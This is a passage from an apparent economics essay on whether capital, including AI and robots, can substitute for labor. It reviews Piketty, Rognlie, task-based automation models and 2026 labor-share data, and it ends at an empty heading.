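| United States | Housing | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| United States | Other | 22.0 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| France | Housing | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| France | Other | 21.3 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| Britain | Housing | 1.2 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Britain | Other | 27.2 | 18.3 | 23.4 |

Rognlie finds that the long-run rise in the net capital share across the seven largest rich economies comes entirely from housing. In each country, capital other than housing earned a smaller share in the 2000s than in the 1950s.

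He attributes much of that rise to scarcity. Building became more expensive, and land near jobs is limited. Households don't cut back much when housing costs more, so they spend a larger part of their income on it. This differs from Piketty's theory, in which capital's share rises because capital is abundant. Much of the income from housing is also *imputed rent*, the amount that statisticians estimate homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

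The later paper also casts doubt on Karabarbounis and Neiman's account. If cheaper equipment had raised capital's share, the value of equipment should have grown relative to income as the share rose. In American corporations, equipment contributed more to capital income in the 1970s and 1980s and less afterward, roughly the opposite of how the capital share moved. Karabarbounis and Neiman's data also begin in 1975, when the net capital share in rich countries was near its lowest point since the war, so they include the share's recovery but not its earlier fall.

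### Subtracting depreciation

Karabarbounis and Neiman's σ of 1.25, even if right, is a gross figure, and Piketty's argument depends on the net σ, which is lower. In Rognlie's example, depreciation is 5 percent, so a fall in the rent from 10 to 8 percent cuts the owner's return from 5 to 3 percent. Using American data for 2013, he calculates that the net σ is about 0.74 times the gross one, so a net σ of 1.5 requires a gross σ of about 2.

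Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey listed 31 estimates of the gross σ. Five were above 1, and only two stay above 1 when Rognlie converts them to net σ. Rognlie also calculates what happens to the net capital share if the ratio of capital to net income doubles. The share falls by half with a gross σ of 1, rises slightly with a σ of 2, and rises by half with a σ of 4.

Piketty's forecast for r − g requires capital and labor to be even more substitutable. He projects that r will fall only from 5.3 to 4.3 percent as world growth falls from 3.8 to 1.5 percent. Rognlie shows that if the net saving rate stays constant, as Piketty assumes, this requires a net elasticity of substitution (σ) of 4.4, about three times Piketty's own estimate.

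Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World*, replied that depreciation matters less if capital has grown because it became cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $100, loses 10 percent of its value each year, and has to earn its owner 5 percent. It rents for $15 a year, of which $5 is net income. If its price drops to $80, it rents for $12 and yields $4, so a third of the rent is still net income. If the price stays at $100 but the required return drops to 3 percent, the rent is $13 and only $3 is left after depreciation.

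When machines get cheaper, the gross and net capital shares move in the same direction, and both rise if the gross σ is above 1. When the required return falls, they can move in opposite directions. Karabarbounis and Neiman report that gross and net labor shares have fallen together in most countries since 1975. In American corporations, the gross labor share fell by 4.7 points and the net labor share by 2.6.

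Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* presented this as support for Piketty, but noted that the argument fails if the labor share fell for reasons other than technology. Rognlie accepts the algebra but disputes the cause. Even a gross σ of 1.25 would not support Piketty's forecast. He expects saving to continue while growth slows, which lowers the return on capital, and subtracting depreciation makes the most difference in that case.

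### What factories do when wages are high

The best evidence that capital and labor have been complements comes from individual factories. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) uses American census records to compare manufacturing plants in high-wage and low-wage areas. These wage differences last a long time, so plants have had time to adjust. But wages might be high in an area because its plants use labor unusually well, so the paper isolates wage differences that come from outside the plants, such as those due to the local climate, which affects how many people want to live there.

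They estimate a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 for a single plant, which means that a plant uses only about 3 to 5 percent more capital per worker where labor costs 10 percent more.

Manufacturing as a whole can adjust in one more way. When wages rise, goods from plants with a lot of machinery become cheaper relative to other goods, and customers buy more of them. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model, the two effects combine as

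$$\sigma_{\text{sector}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{plant}} + \chi\,\varepsilon$$

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices, and χ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labor. If the plant-level σ is 0.5, ε is 3 and χ is 0.07, the σ for the sector is 0.68, and nearly a third of it comes from customers switching. Their actual estimates for US manufacturing are between 0.5 and 0.7.

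In his published comments on Rognlie's paper, Solow suggested that this kind of switching might let an economy absorb much more capital, but said he had no idea how large the effect was. In American manufacturing the effect is too small to bring σ up to 1. It can be larger elsewhere. Raval reports that the same method gives a σ of 1.1 for India, where factories differ much more in how they produce.

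These estimates cover only manufacturing, so they leave out housing and most services. They do allow for some long-run change. When Oberfield and Raval let the available techniques respond to wages and capital costs, their estimate of σ is higher than their main one but still below 1.

Surveys of the literature also suggest that σ has been below 1, which makes capital and labor complements. *Capital in the 22nd Century* relies on a meta-analysis by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2019), who used 2,419 estimates for the United States from 77 studies to put the long-run σ for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, argue that the published average of about 0.9 is too high. Since σ can't be negative, researchers tend to discard estimates that are negative or close to zero, but they keep equally imprecise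 estimates that are too large. After correcting for this and for two common choices of method, one of them the use of differences between countries, Gechert and colleagues get 0.3.

A meta-analysis can correct for selective publication, but it can't supply the information about technology that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified as missing. Hundreds of studies can share an error if they all make the same assumption about how technology changed over time. The factory estimates deserve more weight because they don't require any such assumption.

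Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence, because the results could reflect other differences between the countries, such as their technology or trade policies. Trammell and Patel report that Bentolila and Saint-Paul (2003) found that among countries using the most advanced technology of their time, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. That suggests capital and labor are complements, but Karabarbounis and Neiman also compared countries and concluded that they are substitutes.

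### Steady shares and steady growth

Trammell and Patel also argue from economic history that capital and labor have been complements. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. They write that this stability would be a coincidence if capital could easily replace labor, whereas complements naturally receive stable shares of spending.

A stable share isn't decisive, however. If technology steadily makes workers more productive and capital grows as fast as output, the shares stay constant whatever σ is. Trammell and Patel, following Acemoglu, argue that inventions have mostly raised the productivity of labor because labor is the bottleneck, so saving it is more valuable. By contrast, in their example of an economy where a hundred workers and a thousand robots do the same work, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times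 as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient.

This example is evidence against perfect substitution, but it doesn't rule out Piketty's value of σ. In a competitive economy, making workers 1 percent more efficient raises output by 1 percent times labor's share of income. If that share is 65 percent, making workers more efficient raises output more than making capital more efficient by the same percentage, whether σ is 0.5 or 1.5.

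Acemoglu's theory gives a better argument that σ is below 1. If it is, then when capital's share rises above its usual level, inventors gain more from improving machines, and better machines push the share back down. If σ were above 1, better machines would raise the share further, making it even more profitable to improve them. Stable shares are therefore easier to explain if σ is below 1, provided inventors respond to these incentives.

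Finally, Trammell and Patel point out that the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for a long time. If machines could replace workers easily enough, capital could keep growing by itself, and each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate.

This also rules out only a very high σ. In the earlier example of a tenfold increase in capital, accumulation eventually stops with a gross σ of 2, which is near the top of Piketty's range. Raval likewise concludes that even with σ at the upper end of Piketty's estimates, growth without technical progress would require a much higher saving rate and slower population growth.

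### Why did labor's share fall?

Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2015) quotes Piketty's reply to critics of his estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor: "I do not believe in the basic neoclassical model." He had used that model to answer economists who do believe in it. In the model, a σ slightly above 1 would be enough to explain why the capital-income ratio (β) and the capital share rose together. He thinks globalization, the decline of labor unions, and investors' ability to play countries off against each other are more plausible causes.

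This reply answers part of the criticism, since weak unions could raise the capital share even if σ is 0.5. But a net σ slightly above 1 requires a gross σ of about 1.4 or more, which differs substantially from other economists' findings. The reply also changes the forecast, because if bargaining power and politics raised capital's share, slower growth alone gives no reason to expect the share to keep rising.

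The other proposed causes are hard to separate. Grossman and Oberfield (2021), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, find that published explanations together account for the decline many times over. One reason is that researchers often compare industries or regions, which leaves out effects on wages and interest rates across the economy. Some causes also overlap, as when a company automates because of competition from imports. Researchers may also publish evidence of forces that lower the labor share more readily than evidence of forces that raise it.

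The size of the decline in labor's share of income is uncertain. The best-known American series fell by about 8 percentage points from its peak in the 1950s, mostly after 2000. Grossman and Oberfield cite work that attributes about a third of the apparent American decline to the way statisticians assign the income of the self-employed. Another part comes from the change to counting software and other intellectual property as investment, which adds to measured income but not to wages.

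**Globalization.** Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, cited by Raval, found that labor's share of income fell further in American industries that faced more competition from imports. Their estimates imply that imports could explain about 85 percent of the fall in the share of income paid as wages and salaries between 1993 and 2010. The estimate relies on extending a comparison between industries to the whole economy, which Grossman and Oberfield warn about.

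Karabarbounis and Neiman object that the labor share also fell in China, India and Mexico, where trade should have increased demand for workers. According to NBER's *Trends in Factor Shares*, most of the decline took place within industries. These facts count against the simple explanation that rich countries lost their labor-intensive industries to poor ones. Trade could still be a cause, because a company can move the labor-intensive part of its own production abroad.

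**Market power.** Companies that face little competition can charge a markup over their costs, and the extra profit may go to their owners. When Rognlie broke down the net capital share of American corporations, the value of their buildings, equipment and land explained little of the share's fall before the 1980s or its later recovery. He attributes most of both movements to changes in markups.

Solow called this the paper's most exciting result, but he doubted the numbers because they imply that pure profits averaged about zero over the postwar period and that investors required a return of about 13 percent a year. He also pointed out that workers can receive part of a company's monopoly profit through their wages. He thought it might be no coincidence that owners' share of this profit began to grow around the time of Ronald Reagan's election. If so, the explanations based on market power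 and on weaker unions partly overlap.

**Automation and other changes in technology.** Oberfield and Raval used their estimate of σ to separate the effects of technology and of the relative cost of labor and capital on manufacturing's labor share, which fell between 1970 and 2010. Changes in technology lowered the share by about 20 percentage points, and the decline accelerated after 2000. Wages rose relative to the cost of capital, which raises labor's share when σ is below 1, but not enough to offset the change in technology. They conclude that faster capital accumulation can't explain the decline.

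Their "technology" includes everything that wages and capital costs don't explain, so it covers offshoring as well as automation. Direct evidence on automation was limited when Raval reviewed it in 2019. Computers had replaced many routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale, but studies found no fall in total employment. The number of American bank tellers rose after banks installed cash machines, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. On this evidence, technology in the broad sense is a better explanation than accumulation for manufacturing, but it remains unclear how much of that technology was automation.

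### What past estimates can tell us about new machines

Estimates of σ measure how firms respond to prices when they choose among existing technologies. A factory owner facing high wages in 1987 could buy more of the machines then on sale, but most of those machines needed people to run them. The estimates are therefore good evidence about what happens when an economy builds more of the same kinds of capital, and strong evidence against Piketty's claim that slower growth by itself would raise capital's share.

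These estimates are a much weaker guide to machines that can do work only people could do before. σ differs with the kind of capital. Rognlie cites one study that puts it at 0.93 for equipment and 0.28 for buildings, and Chirinko's survey includes estimates based on computer investment that run as high as 1.58. Rognlie noted in 2014 that buildings make up most of the value of the capital stock, while advanced technology is a small part that hadn't grown much in decades. If computers and robots became a much larger part of the capital stock, σ for the whole economy could rise even if σ for each kind of capital stayed the same.

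Trammell and Patel accept the low estimates of σ and argue that the more wrong Piketty was about the past, the more will change once his assumption becomes true. That is correct if σ does rise, but a low σ in the past is no evidence that it will. Evidence for a rise has to come from what AI and robots can do.

Oberfield and Raval's estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, fell slightly in American manufacturing between 1972 and 2007, even as factories adopted computers and industrial robots.

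## How could AI make capital a substitute for labor?

American factories could add robots for decades without raising σ because a robot usually takes over one step of a job and leaves the others to people. A welding robot replaces the welder, but someone still has to load the parts and check the joint. AI would raise σ if it let machines take over nearly all the steps. Economists study that possibility with a model that divides production into tasks.

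### Tasks that machines can and can't do

Zeira proposed a model of this kind in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it into a standard account of automation. Output depends on many tasks that complement one another. A farm needs tilling, planting and harvesting, and extra tilling adds nothing if nobody harvests the crop. People can do every task, but machines can do only a fraction m of them. In those tasks, capital is a perfect substitute for labor, and one unit of capital does the work of one worker.

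If capital is plentiful enough, firms use machines for every task that machines can do and people for the rest. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that output is then

$$Y = A\left[m^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-m)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where A is overall productivity and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This is the constant-elasticity function from earlier, except that the weights on capital and labor depend on m. The ratio of capital's income to labor's income is

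$$\frac{RK}{wL} = \left(\frac{m}{1-m}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Automation raises capital's share by raising m. Accumulating capital raises K/L, which lowers capital's share when σ is below 1, because the extra machines go into tasks that already have plenty of them.

In this model, the elasticity between capital and labor (σ) would equal the elasticity between tasks if machines never took over new tasks. But firms hand some tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labor more substitutable than the tasks themselves. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, therefore treat the published estimates of σ as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, which they set at 0.3.

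### The race between automation and accumulation

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5 and the economy has ten units of capital per worker. The ratio of capital income to labor income is then (m/(1 − m))² divided by 10. In the table, output and wages are multiples of what one worker produces without machines.

| Tasks machines can do (m) | Capital per worker | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage |
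|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 35% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 62% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 89% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.91 or more | 10 | 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 14% | 21.6 | 18.6 |

Automating 70 percent of tasks instead of half raises the wage, even though labor's share of income falls from 91 to 65 percent. Beyond that, the wage drops quickly. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe two opposing effects. Automation raises productivity, which makes the work people still do more valuable. It also displaces workers, who crowd into the remaining tasks and push down pay. The productivity effect is larger at first, but displacement eventually outweighs it.

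At m = 0.8, each automated task has 12.5 units of capital and each human task has 5 workers. Labor is scarcer, so a worker earns more than a machine. At m of about 0.91, when machines still can't do 9 percent of tasks, both kinds of task have 11 units of input and labor is no longer scarcer. This turning point doesn't depend on σ. Increasing m further doesn't change output or wages. Firms then use machines and people on the same tasks, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, and capital's share of income is K/(K + L), or 10/11.

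Capital accumulation can reverse the result. At m = 0.8, a tenfold increase in capital cuts its share from 62 to 14 percent and makes the wage five times as high. But if m rises from 0.8 to 0.9, capital per worker has to grow about fivefold to keep capital's share at 62 percent.

For most of the postwar period the two forces roughly balanced. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income in those years was 35, 33 and 42 percent. The task figures are rough because they come from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated by each date. Computers provide better evidence for the effect of accumulation. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet computers' share of income fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as the model predicts when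 σ is below 1.

Theory alone doesn't settle whether automation raises capital's share of income. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), find conditions under which capital's share stays constant and well below 100 percent, even as automation becomes nearly complete. Their result relies on the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts toward whatever is essential and hard to improve. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they accumulate data. In its model, automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, and capital's share rises even though tasks are complements.

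### Growth that capital sustains by itself

Trammell and Patel's forecast applies to an economy where m reaches 1, or comes close enough that labor no longer limits production. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they grant that labor's share of income could rise if AI leaves some important goods dependent on people. They argue that once no such goods remain, additional robots stay useful no matter how many there already are, and robot owners' share of income rises toward 100 percent.

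With m = 1, the task model gives Y = A(K + L), which is the case of perfect substitutes. As capital grows, labor's contribution becomes negligible and output approaches AK. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and capital loses a fraction δ of its value each year, capital and output both grow at

$$g = sA - \delta$$

In an ordinary economy, each addition to capital per worker lowers output per unit of capital. Eventually investment only replaces what wears out, and further growth has to come from better technology. Here output per unit of capital stays constant at A, so growth never slows. This requires the whole network of mines, power plants, chip factories and robots to be able to reproduce itself without people, though no single factory has to copy itself.

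The return on capital doesn't fall either, staying at r = A − δ, the rate at which the machines would multiply if their owners reinvested everything. Subtracting g gives r − g = (1 − s)A, so r exceeds g as long as anyone consumes part of output. In this economy the gap is wide even when growth is very fast, whereas Piketty expected it to widen as growth slowed.

Korinek and Suh simulate such an economy with A = 0.5 and δ = 10 percent. Families respond to a 40 percent return by saving 56 percent of output, and the economy grows by 18 percent a year. If the economy starts with ten units of capital per worker, 20 years of growth at that rate would cut labor's share from 9 percent to less than half a percent.

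The 18 percent depends heavily on the saving rate. Jones and Tonetti assume that the United States invests 20 percent of output. With A = 0.5, that investment would add 10 percent a year to the capital stock and depreciation would remove 10 percent, so growth would be close to zero. Full automation makes capital-driven growth possible, but fast growth also requires people, firms or governments to reinvest a much larger share of output than they do now.

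### What would workers earn?

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The wage then equals A, the level of technology, regardless of the amount of capital, so it rises again only if technology improves.

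If automation never quite finishes, its effect on wages and labor's share depends on its speed. Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year and the economy invests 56 percent of output. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep growing and labor keeps a stable share of output if the automation rate is below 9 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so labor's share falls toward zero. Korinek and Suh write that labor's share converges to one in this range, but that must be a slip, since output there approaches AK. Above 18 percent, automation outpaces capital accumulation, and wages fall to A and stay there.

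They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse within a few years, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make labor scarce again relative to capital.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches similar conclusions about labor's share without assuming that one machine equals one worker. He assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. Some work may take so much computing that people are still worth paying to do it. A worker's pay can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, and people specialize in whatever saves the most computing. Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labor's share goes to zero.

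Restrepo's figures also show how far off that point could be, even with the right software. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, people would still do most of the work until the world had built far more hardware. The wait would be shorter if AI needed less computation than a brain.

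He also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. He imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they produce as they did before. Competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, so the move can't raise total output. The workers' wages, which equal the output the rest of the economy loses when they leave, must therefore be at least as much as they produce in the zone.

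This differs from Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's earlier economy has no computing power, and workers are the only scarce input. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with 4.6 units of capital each, which they rent at about 16 percent a year. After full automation the rent is 50 percent, because the same capital can now produce output without workers. Workers who moved to a separate zone could no longer afford the equipment that made them productive. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails when production needs other scarce resources. Ordinary buildings and machines are scarce, at least for a while, so Korinek and Suh's result is the better guide to the transition.

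### How long can a few tasks hold output back?

If machines never take over the last tasks, output per worker has a ceiling however much capital there is. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ = 0.5 and machines can do a share m of tasks, the ceiling is 1/(1 − m)² times what a worker produces without machines. That is 25 times at m = 0.8, 400 times at m = 0.95 and 10,000 times at m = 0.99. As the economy approaches its ceiling, almost all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. This is the reverse of Trammell and Patel's prediction about income shares, but output can still grow many times over first.

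Jones and Tonetti call such tasks *weak links*. They calculate how much output would rise if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If AI did all software work this way, which accounts for about 2 percent of American output, output would rise by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less if it is 0.3. If AI did half of all labor this way, their stand-in for cognitive work, output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

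These numbers are low partly because the calculation treats displaced workers as idle. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled the labor there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. Investment in other machines would add more. The gain would still be limited, because an economy with unlimited thinking would still be short of buildings, nurses and electricians.

Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates a great deal only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

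Jones and Tonetti also simulate the decades ahead in a model where automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They consider three long-run cases. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes and capital's share reaches 100 percent. If a few percent of tasks always need people, growth slows to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5 percent a year, and capital's share falls to zero. If the share of tasks done by people shrinks forever without reaching zero, capital's share stays near 36 percent.

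The timing depends on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The three cases look almost identical for 75 years, so data from the coming decades would be little help in predicting whether labor's share will approach zero or 100 percent. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth is close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income suggests the model leaves out physical limits, but the difference in speed between the two scenarios doesn't depend on that result.

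Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040 and predicts at least 30 percent, mainly on the grounds that automation will come earlier than they assume. The dispute is largely about which historical record is relevant. Jones and Tonetti's slower calibration averages over all kinds of machines, including trucks and cash registers, while their faster one assumes that every machine improves like a computer.

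Trammell and Patel have a separate argument against permanent weak links. If the economy keeps growing and labor keeps a share of income above zero, wages must grow without limit. Any machine that can do a job at some price, however high, will then eventually be cheaper than the person doing it. Rising wages therefore create the incentive to automate the last human tasks. The argument fails only for tasks that no machine can do at any price, or that customers want a person to do.

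Restrepo adds that unautomated work need not slow growth. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Energy, food, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while literature, hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Firms eventually automate every bottleneck, because the price of a task that limits growth keeps rising. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where their pay is below the cost of the computing that could replace them. On this view, the labor share could be close to zero even if there were still plenty of human jobs.

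How abruptly workers' pay changes during the transition depends on what is scarce. Restrepo finds that if computing is the limit, pay changes gradually as people move from one task to the next. If software is the limit and computing is plentiful, firms adopt each new capability immediately, and the pay of the affected workers can drop suddenly.

### Albrecht's condition

In Economic Forces, Brian Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel jump from easy substitution straight to an economy where labor earns almost nothing. He argues that firms will rent another machine if it adds enough value to justify the rent. As machines multiply, the next one adds less value, even if it works just as well, because customers will pay less for the trillionth chip than for the first. Savers will pay for another machine only if the rent covers depreciation and leaves them a reward for waiting, perhaps 3 to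 5 percent a year. Accumulation stops when the rent falls to that level, which Albrecht calls the *hurdle rate*.

He sees two ways for labor's share to approach zero. Capital and labor could be perfect substitutes, so that people have no advantage at any task. Or labor could keep some value while capital grows without limit, which requires the rent on capital to stay above the hurdle rate however much capital there is. Otherwise capital's share eventually stops rising, and labor keeps a substantial income.

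The phrase "robots building robots" could describe several changes, and Albrecht lists four:

- Machines might need fewer people to run and repair them.
- Robots might supply their own energy and materials.
- Building and installing machines might become cheaper.
- Capital might move more easily to wherever it earns the most.

Each makes unlimited accumulation more likely, but none guarantees it. Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel never show whether the effects are large enough.

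Fast progress also raises the hurdle rate, because owners lose money when new machines make old ones obsolete. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 5 percent of its value a year to physical wear and another 20 to 30 percent to obsolescence. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate of 30 percent a year for GPUs, the chips that run most AI, compared with the traditional rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. If depreciation were 30 percent and the reward for waiting were 3 percent, machines would have to earn 33 percent a year, no matter how many there were.

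Full automation in the task model resolves part of this objection. The rent stays at A however much capital accumulates, so "at every level of capital, forever" reduces to one comparison between A and the hurdle rate. Full automation also makes capital and labor perfect substitutes, so Albrecht's two routes become the same. Labor's share can be small long before capital is infinite, and is already 9 percent with ten units of capital per worker.

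It is still unclear whether A would exceed the hurdle. Korinek and Suh's A of 0.5 is well above a hurdle of 14 percent. It also exceeds the 34 percent hurdle their model implies if depreciation is 30 percent, but growth falls from 18 to 8 percent a year. If A were one third, about what today's economy produces per unit of capital, the break-even hurdle would be 33 percent, so capital would stop growing at a hurdle of 34 percent. Nobody has measured A for an economy run by robots. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent, but they don't derive a figure.

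I think the 33 percent overstates the problem, however, because obsolescence, unlike wear, also lowers the price for the next investor. A chip becomes obsolete when a new one does the same work for less money. Suppose a robot costs $100, earns $20 a year, loses 5 percent of its value to wear each year, and falls in price by 25 percent a year. If investors also require 3 percent for waiting, it has to earn $33 a year, so nobody buys it. Two years later the same robot costs $56 and has to earn about $18.60 a year, so it is profitable to buy. If progress continues, the return on each new dollar invested keeps rising. If progress stops, so does obsolescence, and the required return drops to 8 percent.

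This reasoning assumes that the robot still earns $20 when there are many more robots. That holds under full automation, but while some tasks still need people, each additional robot lowers what the others earn. Obsolescence could therefore slow accumulation considerably during the transition, the period Albrecht cares most about, without preventing capital-driven growth afterward.

### Land, energy and materials

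Albrecht's condition also fails if production needs something that machines can't make more of. Robots can build factories and power plants, but not land, minerals or sunlight. Korinek and Suh add such a fixed resource, M, to the fully automated economy:

$$Y = A(K+L)^{\alpha}M^{1-\alpha}$$

Owners of the resource receive a share 1 − α of income. Each new machine now has less of the resource to work with, so the rent on machines falls as capital grows, and accumulation stops when that rent reaches the hurdle rate.

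That could take a very long time. If the resource share is 10 percent, there is one unit of the resource per worker, and the other parameters match Trammell and Patel's simulations, capital stops growing at about 118,000 units per worker, when output is roughly 10,000 times its starting level. With a resource share of 20 percent, output rises only about twentyfold. Trammell and Patel put the share of natural resources in world income today at around 5 percent, with few signs of an increase, and infer that resources won't limit growth for a long time. They presume that the share would rise to 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the planet.

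Their inference depends on the share staying low along the way. Korinek and Suh's formula holds it constant, which implies that producers can always use more capital and less of the resource. If robots and energy were strong complements, energy's price would rise faster than its use could fall, so its share would grow and the limit would arrive much earlier. Restrepo counters that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

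The resource limit does not preserve labor's share. Albrecht is right that capital's share would stay below 100 percent, but in this example the other 10 percent goes to the owners of land and minerals. Workers get less than a thousandth of 1 percent, and the wage settles at 0.14 units of output, compared with 0.5 without the limit. The limit hurts workers even when some tasks are still done only by people. In a version where machines never finish taking over human tasks, Korinek and Suh find that wages peak after about ten years and that labor stops being scarce after 25, because capital accumulation slows while automation continues.

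## Does AI act as a substitute for labor in the data so far?

American workers received 52.8 percent of business income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the government began counting in 1947 (Fortune, 2026). Trammell and Patel expect AI to push the labor share down in the long run, but an oil shock or weaker competition can lower it too. More informative measurements include AI capital's income as it gets cheaper, pay and employment in the jobs AI can do, and the amount of labor still needed to build more machines.

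### The labor share in 2026

More than half of the ten-point drop in labor's share since the last century happened at least five years before ChatGPT came out. In the same official series, which covers businesses outside farming, the share averaged 63 percent from 1947 to 2000 and 57.2 percent from 2010 to early 2017, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*. The comparison is rough because the government revises the series.

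The level of labor's share also depends on what counts as income. The Tax Foundation calculates that pay and benefits made up 50.4 percent of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. The other 49.6 percent includes depreciation, taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed, as well as profit.

The latest quarter's figures have explanations that don't involve AI. Output grew 1.7 percent with only 0.3 percent more hours, while compensation rose 2.6 percent, which was flat or slightly down after oil-driven inflation. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the gap largely predate the AI boom. Alex Imas disagrees in part, writing in the March 2026 update of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national figures were starting to show gains from AI. But higher productivity doesn't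 show whether AI is substituting for labor, since a machine can raise output per hour by replacing workers or by helping them.

Profits also reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP. Replacing people with machines would increase the share of firms' income that pays for machines, while greater market power would increase the share left over after firms had paid for both workers and machines. The official labor share falls in either case.

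Official statistics also leave out some of the income from AI. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in August 2026 that they omit most of the income the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of that income is probably profit, so counting it would lower the labor share further.

### The price of AI and its share of income

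Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose watching two numbers together: the share of income that goes to AI capital and the rental price of that capital. With the constant-elasticity function from earlier, the two are related by

$$\ln\frac{s_{AI}}{s_L} = \text{constant} + (\sigma - 1)\ln\frac{w}{r_{AI}}$$

where s_AI and s_L are the income shares of AI capital and labor, w is the wage and r_AI the rental price of AI capital. Suppose that price falls by 38.5 percent while wages stay the same. If σ is 0.5, AI capital's income falls by 22 percent relative to labor's. If σ is 1.5, it rises by 28 percent.

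The 38.5 percent is their estimate of how fast the price falls each year, adjusted for the models' benchmark scores. They collected the launch prices of 21 leading AI models from March 2023 to March 2026 and fitted a trend to 19 of them. The price per token, a chunk of text averaging about three quarters of a word, fell by 24.5 percent a year. They then divided each price by the model's score on a composite of benchmarks, which gave the 38.5 percent decline, with a confidence interval from 14 to 56 percent.

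This adjustment for quality is weak. The benchmark scale sets one model at 130 points and another at 150 by convention, so we can't conclude that the second does 15 percent more work. Different anchor values would give a different rate of decline for the same models. The paper's formula for the rental price also subtracts the expected fall in the price of AI capital, although its derivation requires adding it, because an owner has to charge more today for a machine that will soon be worth less. This error doesn't affect the estimated trend if prices fall at a steady rate.

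The share of American business income going to software and software research has grown sharply since 2017. Together with falling prices, this would suggest a σ above 1 if, as the formula assumes, technology doesn't change which tasks AI can do. But if AI takes over new tasks, its share can rise even when σ is below 1, so income shares and prices alone can't separate easy substitution from automation.

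Much of the rise also took place in the industries that produce software, which make up only about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy. The increase elsewhere was modest, partly because of accounting. When a company rents AI through the cloud, it records an ordinary expense, and the capital income appears at the cloud provider. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back, the share in other industries rises noticeably, but they can't separate AI from ordinary cloud computing. The same accounting problem biases estimates of σ in AI-using industries downward.

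### Estimates of the elasticity

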